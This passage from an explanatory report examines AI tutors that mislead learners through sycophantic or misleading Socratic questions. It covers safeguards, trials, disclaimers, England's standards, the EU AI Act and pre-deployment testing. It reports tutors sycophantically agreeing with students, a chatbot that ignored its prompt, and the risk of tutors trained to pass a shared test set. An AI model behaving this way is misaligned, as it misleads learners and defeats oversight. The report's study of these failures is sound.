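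How well this safeguard works depends on how carefully people read the drafts. The teachers in the trial were experienced and knew that researchers were watching. When asked about LearnLM's most useful feature, 82.4% of them chose the ability to support several students at once. That is also when a person is most likely to approve a plausible draft without comparing it with what the student wrote. The researchers didn't plant any errors to see how many the teachers would catch. Reading a thousand good drafts for every bad one is dull work, and reviewers may do it less well after a year than after seven weeks.

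### Hints that teachers wrote in advance

Teachers' work is cheaper when they do it beforehand. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach in high-school mathematics with two GPT-4 tutors, an ordinary chatbot and a version with guardrails and teacher-written hints. According to Asher and colleagues' summary, students learned less with the ordinary chatbot than they would have without it, and the guarded version removed that loss. But students with the guarded version learned no more than classmates who practised with a textbook and notes.

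Asher and colleagues attribute the harm from chatbots like the unguarded one mainly to students asking for answers and skipping the work. If they are right, the guardrails worked by stopping the tutor from giving answers away, so the trial is weak evidence about misleading hints. Still, a teacher's hint should make the tutor less likely to guide students toward a wrong answer, and a teacher who knows the common mistakes can avoid wording that invites them.

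A written hint can still fail to address a student's mistake. Eedi gives the same hint to everyone who picks a particular wrong option, on the assumption that they share a misconception, but some will have guessed or misread the question. Because the hint is fixed, no new errors can enter it during a lesson, but it also can't be adapted for a puzzled student. This may partly explain why only 65.4% of Eedi's students got the question right after reading a hint, compared with over 90% of those who had a tutor.

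### A wrapper of extra instructions

Most teachers who set up a chatbot won't write hints for every problem or read every message. For them, Liu and colleagues built a wrapper around the chatbots in EduWild, the collection described in the previous section. The wrapper leaves the teacher's instructions unchanged and adds three things. Before anyone uses the chatbot, an LLM lists what the teacher expects students to do, with a supporting quotation for each item. The chatbot then opens by introducing itself. It also gets six further instructions with every reply, one for each of the most common failures in the original conversations.

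The instruction on incorrect content is to check "reasoning, calculations and feedback against the visible information" and to acknowledge when evidence is lacking. If the model follows it, this could help against wrong targets, missed errors and false alarms. Another instruction is to make only one request per reply and not to assume that a "yes" has answered an ambiguous question with several parts, which was a repeated problem in the recordings. However, the wrapper has no answer key and no second program to check the replies, so any improvement depends on the same model following the instructions.

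Liu and colleagues tested the wrapper on ten of the chatbots with 200 American college students, half of whom got the original version. An LLM judge counted how many of the six targeted failures appeared in each conversation, and the average fell from 1.41 to 0.49, a drop of 65.2%. The table also includes three failures that the wrapper didn't specifically target.

| Share of conversations with the failure | Original chatbot | With the wrapper |
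|---|---|---|
| Incorrect content | 10.3% | 2.1% |
| Several questions at once, mostly unanswered | 27.7% | 1.1% |
| Skipped a step the teacher asked for | 43.9% | 32.2% |
| Same question or explanation over and over (not targeted) | 17.8% | 2.8% |
| Guiding questions for too long (not targeted) | 17.5% | 0.8% |
| Full solution too early (not targeted) | 6.0% | 9.8% |

Incorrect content fell by about 8 percentage points, with a plausible range of roughly 3 to 14. Each group had only 100 conversations, so the difference is about eight conversations. The category includes misgraded answers, but Liu and colleagues don't give separate figures for missed errors and false alarms in the trial, so it isn't clear whether the wrapper made the chatbots better at judging students' work.

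Much of the improvement may well have come from something other than better tutoring. Only three of the ten chatbots tutored or coached students in a subject, while four answered questions about things like due dates and attendance. In the setup Liu and colleagues describe, the chatbots could see the names of attached files but could not read the files. A chatbot that stops making up due dates makes fewer errors, even if it is no better at following a student's algebra.

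The test also favored the wrapper in some ways. The wrapper's instructions describe the same failures that the judge was looking for, and the students were playing a part for a few minutes instead of doing their own coursework. Nobody measured what they learned. The last row of the table shows a drawback. When the wrapper discouraged long strings of questions, the chatbots became slightly quicker to give the solution, though the interval for this difference isn't reported. This might reduce the risk of misleading scaffolding, since a stated solution is easier to check, but it defeats the purpose of a Socratic tutor.

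### Lower grades without misleading hints

A tutor could pass every test so far and still leave students worse off. In autumn 2025, the University of Maryland ran a trial of its own AI study assistant with 2,379 undergraduates (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*). The paper's lead author, Jing Liu, isn't connected with EduWild. The researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor had selected.

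Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had access to the assistant, and participation in online activities such as quizzes and discussions was 0.90 SD lower. A newer version of the paper, Liu, Sweet and colleagues' *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, estimates that grades fell by 0.29 SD across all the courses, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

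Misleading questions are unlikely to explain this, because the assistant's tutoring mode, which guided students toward an answer, was off by default. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, quotes the researchers as saying that only two instructors had it on at the end of the term. Students asked for information, explanations or solutions in 73.8% of their requests and for feedback on their own work in only 0.7%, so the assistant rarely had any work to misjudge.

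The researchers suspect that the assistant displaced other ways of learning. Students who used it were more likely than classmates who didn't to say they asked their instructor fewer questions. If so, even an assistant whose replies are all right could do harm, because students might stop taking the practice quizzes or talking to the instructor.

But the assistant probably didn't lower grades this much. Only about 15% of students with access ever used it, and 40% of those had a single session. If the whole 0.29 SD drop came from the users, their grades would have had to fall by an average of about 1.9 SD (0.29 ÷ 0.15), enough to move an average student to the bottom 3% of the class. A few short chats can't plausibly do that, and Bartanen also argues that such large effects are implausible with so little use. The assistant's presence could have changed how instructors taught or how students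 used other AI tools. The drop could also be due to chance, because the trial randomised 30 instructors rather than individual students, so a few strict graders in one group could have skewed the result despite the large number of students.

The university hasn't drawn a firm conclusion either. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) quotes its provost as saying "we don't have clear findings from the study", and the university is holding off on a wider release. The trial suggests that a tutor might do harm without misleading anyone, but it is poor evidence of how often that happens.

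*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result from a larger trial of 7,200 students over three terms. The researchers encouraged instructors to design their own AI tools and randomly assigned classes to start immediately or a term later. Scores on exams without AI, mostly supervised and on paper, rose by 0.32 SD, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59. Nineteen classes had coaching chatbots that used some form of Socratic questioning. But most classes combined several tools, such as simulations and exam practice, and the trial was too small to tell which tools helped.

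Having a teacher design the tutor offers some protection, but it doesn't give the teacher full control. One professor in the trial said of a chatbot, "I changed the prompt several times, but it kept giving out details". Of the 1,157 students who commented on what they disliked or would improve, 10.5% wanted more accurate replies, so the chatbots probably made errors in classes that gained on average.

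Oreopoulos and Low found a smaller gain in the two-year Khanmigo trial. Students with access to the tutor, which was instructed to coach rather than give answers, improved by 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year, about what students gain from practising on Khan Academy without the AI tutor.

An average like this can hide a group of learners whom the tutor misled. Suppose a tutor raises the chance of a right answer by 10 percentage points for nine learners in ten, but lowers it by 50 points for the tenth, who learns a false rule. The average still rises by 4 points (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50), and the researchers report a success. To find the misled learners, they would have to compare individual wrong answers on the later test with what the tutor said.

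## Warnings to learners and official standards

The safeguards in those trials all changed the tutor or its messages. A simpler approach is to make learners more careful, for example by ending each reply with a reminder that the tutor can make mistakes. The children in the Scratch study saw a video with this warning, yet many still trusted the tutor's answers completely.

Other researchers have tested warnings more systematically, but their tutors either gave wrong statements and advice or made no mistakes. No published study appears to have tested whether a warning helps learners resist a misleading question.

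### Shorter replies and constant doubt

Users of the statistics chatbot had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. In a later study, also quasi-experimental, Li and colleagues, who included some of the researchers behind that chatbot, either shortened a similar chatbot's replies or made it express uncertainty every time.

Shorter replies helped people detect errors that involved a logical fallacy, perhaps because a bad inference is easier to see with less text around it. But people who got shorter replies didn't consult other resources any more often, and a beginner can catch some errors, such as a false definition, only by looking them up.

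Shortening replies would probably help less with a Socratic tutor. Its replies are usually short already, and they leave the inference to the learner.

Constant signals of uncertainty made people adopt fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers but had mixed effects on learning. Li and colleagues conclude that such signals need to be more credible, and that learners need to stay engaged even if they stop using the chatbot. Learners who stop using a chatbot lose its correct help along with its errors.

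A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a tutor is right on 95 of 100 problems, and a learner working alone would get half of them right. A learner who always follows the tutor gets 95 right and adopts 5 wrong answers. If constant doubt makes the learner ignore the tutor on 20 problems chosen at random, the learner adopts only 4 of the tutor's wrong answers but gets just 86 problems right (76 with the tutor and 10 alone). Indiscriminate doubt raises the score only if the tutor is right less often than the learner would be alone.

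### A disclaimer at the end of every reply

In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues report an experiment from early 2024 in which a tutor left students worse off, though nobody had planned it. The 199 students were taking a databases course at a Canadian university. Their tutor ran on GPT-4, now long out of date, and had instructions to offer hints and clarifications but no direct solutions. Students first answered a question alone, choosing any number of five options, and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help.

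The question was hard, and the tutor often explained it badly. Bo and colleagues suspect the tutor was sycophantic, because many students asked questions like "is option c correct?" On average, students lost 0.10 marks out of 1 when they revised their answers, while their confidence rose by almost a full point on a seven-point scale. No group revised without the tutor, so second thoughts alone could explain some of the loss, but the rise in confidence is still worrying.

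For some students, chosen at random, the tutor ended each reply with a disclaimer such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy."

| | With disclaimer | Without disclaimer | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in mark (out of 1) | −0.05 | −0.14 | 0.06 |
| Average number of options changed | 1.04 | 1.26 | 0.19 |
| Average words per student message | 26 | 22 | 0.03 |

Only the difference in message length is significant by the usual standard. Bo and colleagues say the disclaimer improved performance, which is a little strong for a p-value of 0.06. Students who saw it still lost marks on average. The longer messages may be useful in themselves, because a tutor is less likely to misread a learner who explains more.

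The experiment also tested the effect of disclosing the tutor's purpose. Before using the tutor, some students saw its full hidden instructions, some saw a summary of its goals, and the rest read an unrelated text. Neither disclosure had a significant effect on marks. But students who had seen the full instructions gained less confidence in their answers than those who had read the unrelated text. Bo and colleagues don't know why. Students could learn from the instructions that the tutor would withhold solutions, but not whether it had the right one.

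### A warning about a tutor that made no mistakes

A warning can change what learners do even if the tutor is always right. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief studied 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo who were practising simultaneous equations. A cartoon fox gave the students error-free hints that the researchers had written in advance.

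A message introducing the tutor, Maddox, appeared three times. One group read that Maddox can make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The other group read only "Please read Maddox's messages carefully!" This is a good comparison because both groups read a reminder to pay attention, but only one read that the tutor might be wrong.

The students who read about mistakes asked for an average of 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 in the other group. Their error rate and time per step didn't differ significantly. Cancelled classes kept many students from taking the final test, so the study has no results on learning.

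Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the warned students may have questioned Maddox's feedback and wanted clarification. If so, they took their doubts back to the same tutor. A tutor that has misread the problem will probably base a second hint on the same misreading.

The researchers also suggest that the warning may have made students more aware of their uncertainty. This could hurt students with a misleading tutor, because a learner who is less sure of a right answer is easier to talk out of it. Because the experiment used an error-free tutor, it can't show whether either effect would help or hurt students when the tutor is wrong.

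### Exposing students to deliberate false replies

Students might learn more from seeing a chatbot fail than from reading that it can. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had 115 children and teenagers build their own chatbots with software designed to sometimes give false replies. A separate model graded each student's instructions to the chatbot for clarity, specificity and coherence. If any grade was low, the software rewrote the chatbot's reply to make it false but still fluent. Nothing on the screen revealed this, and students couldn't turn it off.

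The middle-school and high-school students rated their awareness of AI errors higher after the workshop than before it. The study had no comparison group, and the workshop also taught students about such errors directly, so the false replies may not have caused the increase. Students could also rate their awareness higher without getting better at spotting a false reply.

Students may also have learned one wrong lesson from the design. Because the software stopped falsifying replies once a student's instructions were good enough, students could easily conclude that good instructions prevent errors. One middle-schooler told the chatbot to always double-check its information and reported that this "helped a lot". The student had no way to tell whether the new rule had made the chatbot more careful or had only raised the grade enough to switch off the false replies.

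Middle-schoolers who knew that AI makes mistakes still built chatbots that sounded certain. On a scale from 1 to 3, they set their chatbots' confidence at 2.62 on average. One student described two chatbots as "pretty trustworthy" because they did what they were meant to do, although one of them was meant to give wrong answers. Ozturk and colleagues conclude that teaching children that AI can be wrong may not be enough to make them check it.

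In a more focused exercise, students are told to look for mistakes in a particular piece of work. *Beyond the Perfect Assistant* (2026) describes AlgoGPT, a programming tutor with two modes. In one, the student writes code and gets Socratic feedback. In the other, the student gives instructions in plain language, and AlgoGPT writes code with subtle mistakes for the student to review.

AlgoGPT's deliberate mistakes are in the code, which a student can run. In a similar exercise for Socratic tutoring, students could look for what is wrong with a question, such as the word "equal" in the price dialogue. This would at least let them practice noticing a false presupposition, but nobody appears to have tested it.

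### Why a warning on every message helps so little

Learners who see a general warning know that some of a tutor's messages are wrong, but not which ones. If the warning accompanies both right and wrong messages, it gives learners no reason to suspect one message more than another.

Suppose a tutor sends 200 messages, 10 of which are misleading. If every message carries a warning, 5% of the messages with warnings are misleading. If the tutor instead put warnings on 80% of the misleading messages and 10% of the others, 8 misleading messages and 19 good ones would carry warnings, so about 30% of the messages with warnings would be misleading.

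| | Messages with a warning | Misleading messages among them | Misleading messages found by checking 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning on every message | 200 | 10 | 1.35 on average |
| Selective warning | 27 | 8 | 8 |

Learners with the selective warning would find about six times as many misleading messages for the same effort, assuming that checking a message always reveals the problem. A constant warning may still lead learners to check more overall. But learners who see the same sentence 200 times may stop reading it, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their disclaimer's effect could wear off.

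To warn learners, the tutor would have to detect signs that it might be wrong. A model may have some sign that a long calculation is unreliable, but it may have none that its answer key is wrong or that it has misread a child's screen. The software in the study by Ozturk and colleagues had a button that sent a reply to another model for fact-checking. This could catch errors that the first model didn't flag. But fact-checking reviews claims, so it has nothing to check in a question such as "So do the rise and the fall cancel?"

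Standard disclaimers have the same limitation. A reminder to verify the tutor's information makes little sense after a reply that is only a question. It would be more useful to tell learners that the tutor questions right and wrong answers alike, as suggested earlier. The tutor could also invite the learner to object, for example, "If you think your first answer was right, explain why before changing it." The tutor can give either message without detecting a mistake of its own.

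### England's product safety standards

Many of the students in the databases course preferred a guarantee that the tutor was reliable to having to check it themselves. Some said they would trust it because their instructor had approved it. Pupils may likewise trust a tutor because their school chose it, so the requirements in official standards matter.

The UK Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out safety standards for AI products in English schools and colleges. The current version of this guidance, dated 19 January 2026, is mainly for developers and suppliers. Under the guidance, products that pupils use should not give final answers or full solutions by default. They should start with hints or partial steps, ask pupils for their own thinking, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt.

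The main worry behind these rules is that pupils will let the AI do their thinking. In a speech published by the Department for Education, the education secretary said that the updated standards "prevent AI acting as a substitute for cognitive development". A tutor that asks only questions would easily satisfy this part of the standards, even if its questions led pupils to wrong answers.

Other parts are more relevant to misleading scaffolding. Products should not use manipulative or persuasive strategies, which include sycophancy, "deceiving or misleading the user" and showing unjustified confidence. A broad reading of the ban on misleading users would cover the tutor in the price dialogue. But the ban appears in a list with guilt, threats and pressure to conform, and a tutor that gets a percentage problem wrong isn't following a strategy. It also doesn't explicitly show unjustified confidence,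 because it never states an answer.

The standards have no explicit rule about how often a tutor may be wrong about its subject. They do require "sufficient testing" with realistic users, initially and before the release of each new version. Products are also expected to perform consistently as intended, and a tutor that leads pupils from right answers to wrong ones doesn't. A supplier would miss this fault if every scripted pupil in its tests gave wrong answers, or if the tests only checked whether the tutor gives answers away.

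Gradual disclosure offers some protection. If the tutor eventually shows a full solution, the learner can check it. If the tutor had the right answer but misread the learner's work, the learner could also see that it had wrongly flagged an error. But the standards only specify when a product may show a solution and don't require it to show one.

Two other details could work against a careful learner:

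- Products should track when pupils hand their thinking over to the system, including by clicking a button that reveals the full solution. A pupil who does this to check a suspicious hint could appear in the teacher's report as avoiding work.
- To avoid seeming human, products should not use statements such as "I think". A developer who wants the tutor to express doubt would have to replace "I'm not sure" with something like "This hint may be wrong."

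The standards also require products to record prompts and responses, which would let a school find misleading conversations afterwards. But the regular reports to teachers cover other things, such as pupils' time on the product and their emotional engagement with it, and the standards don't require anyone to count how often the tutor questioned a correct answer.

It isn't clear how many products meet the standards. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, suspects that many tools in schools don't yet meet the new sections. The University of Oxford, in its *Call for Submissions*, asks for imagined examples of what the standards mean in practice, because it and the department are still working on a guide. One useful example would be a tutor questioning a correct answer.

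Kenney reported in Schools Week that the department has chosen eight suppliers, including Google and Pearson, for a trial of AI tutoring tools. The scheme could reach up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils within two years, and human tutors worry about a lack of oversight. The UK government says the tools must meet UK safety standards and follow the national curriculum, and that suppliers will report on the tools' impact when the pilot ends.

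### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places extra legal duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include educational systems meant to "evaluate learning outcomes, including when those outcomes are used to steer" the learning process, as quoted in slides from Media & Learning (2026).

These duties don't apply yet. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the deadline for education systems has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission linked the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and other tools that companies need in order to comply.

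The category was probably not written with misleading questions in mind. The European Commission explains that AI systems in education can determine the course of a person's education and career, and that badly designed ones can violate the right to education or perpetuate discrimination. These risks are most obvious in admissions and grading. A pupil who wrongly concludes that a 20% rise and a 20% fall cancel out suffers a smaller, less visible harm.

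Whether a tutor falls into the category depends largely on what its provider intends it to do. A mathematics program that a school uses to mark answers and choose each pupil's next lesson seems to fit the wording well. A Socratic tutor is a less clear case. It has to judge an answer before it can choose the next question, so it arguably evaluates learning and steers it. But its provider could say it is meant for practice and doesn't evaluate anyone.

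A study mode that students use at home is even less certain to count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) discuss a related category, for systems that assess what level of education a person should receive. They exclude a tool that recommends courses directly to students because it isn't intended for use by an educational institution. The same reasoning would exclude a study mode that no school has adopted, but the category for evaluating learning has its own wording, and a court might read it differently.

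The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte points out in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that the guidelines are a draft with no timetable for adoption, and that even the final version won't be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

The Act also exempts some systems that do only preparatory work. In one of the draft's examples, an AI tool suggests questions that a teacher could use to assess whether a student is ready for a course. A tutor that questions students directly would have more trouble qualifying, because no teacher decides whether to use each question.

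If a tutor does count as high-risk, the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and human oversight. Whether the accuracy requirement would catch a misleading tutor that asks only questions depends on how the provider measures accuracy. The tutor could get a perfect score if the provider counts only false statements. Checking whether the tutor challenged correct answers or accepted wrong ones would reveal those errors. Human oversight would help only if the person responsible reads some whole conversations, because a single question may look harmless.

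From December 2027, providers will also have to report serious incidents involving high-risk education systems, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, though a learner's false belief about percentages would be unlikely to count as one.

The Commission has separately updated its advice for teachers and school leaders on using AI. Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission* describes the advice as non-binding and lists transparency and human oversight among its subjects. On its own, such advice would help catch a misleading tutor only if a teacher followed it closely enough to notice where the tutor's questions were leading.

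### Testing tutors before pupils use them

Neither the English standards nor the EU Act sets a test that a tutor must pass before it may question a pupil who is already right. Li's dissertation argues for caution in deploying imperfect AI learning content and offers guidelines for assessing its impact first. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, which introduced EduFrameTrap, Kasneci and Kasneci go further and call on developers to test for "educational safety", which they define as how well a tutor avoids increasing the risk of lasting misconceptions, misplaced confidence or overreliance.

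That definition would cover the price dialogue, but EduFrameTrap tests only whether a tutor stops correcting a misconception when a student presses it to agree. The learner in the price dialogue had no misconception and didn't press the tutor to agree, so a tutor could pass EduFrameTrap and still mislead that learner.

Kasneci and Kasneci don't claim that every wrong reply is dangerous, and they reserve the safety label for tutors that systematically back away from a correction under pressure. One objection to treating bad teaching as a safety problem is that a bad lesson is a fault in quality, like a confusing textbook chapter. On this view, better instructions and existing tests of factual accuracy are enough, and calling every teaching fault a safety problem weakens the word "safety".

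The objection has some force, since textbooks contain errors too and nobody calls a misprint a safety failure. But a misprint is the same in every copy, so a teacher who finds it can warn the whole class. A tutor's misleading questions may appear in only one conversation, and the learner may think the mistake was their own. Schools can't easily choose the better product if they never see this fault, which is a good reason to test for it in advance, whether or not anyone calls it a safety problem.

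The other objection is that testing takes money and time. Running the dialogues is cheap, as the $2,000 truss test showed, but judging them well is slow. Suppose a tutor misleads learners in 1% of conversations. The chance that none of 300 independent test conversations is misleading is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A developer therefore needs about 300 conversations without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to be as confident that it is below 0.1%. Reading 3,000 conversations at five minutes each takes 250 hours.

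The English standards call for retesting every new version, so suppliers would pay for testing repeatedly, which is much harder for a small supplier than for Google. An LLM judge would reduce the cost, but people would still have to settle the doubtful cases, as they did for EduFrameTrap. A cheaper option is for all suppliers to share one public set of test conversations, though developers might then train their tutors to pass it.

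Even a large test may not predict what happens in a classroom. The Scratch tutor, for example, missed errors far more often with children than in its pilot. Neagu and colleagues point out that tests of AI tutors usually assume students will follow the guidance, while real students often ignore it. A test using a scripted student who always goes along with the tutor would therefore overestimate how often learners end up with a false belief. Such a student is still useful for finding misleading questions. If it starts with the right answer, accepts everything the tutor's questions presuppose and ends up wrong, the developer has found a fault that a check for false statements would miss.
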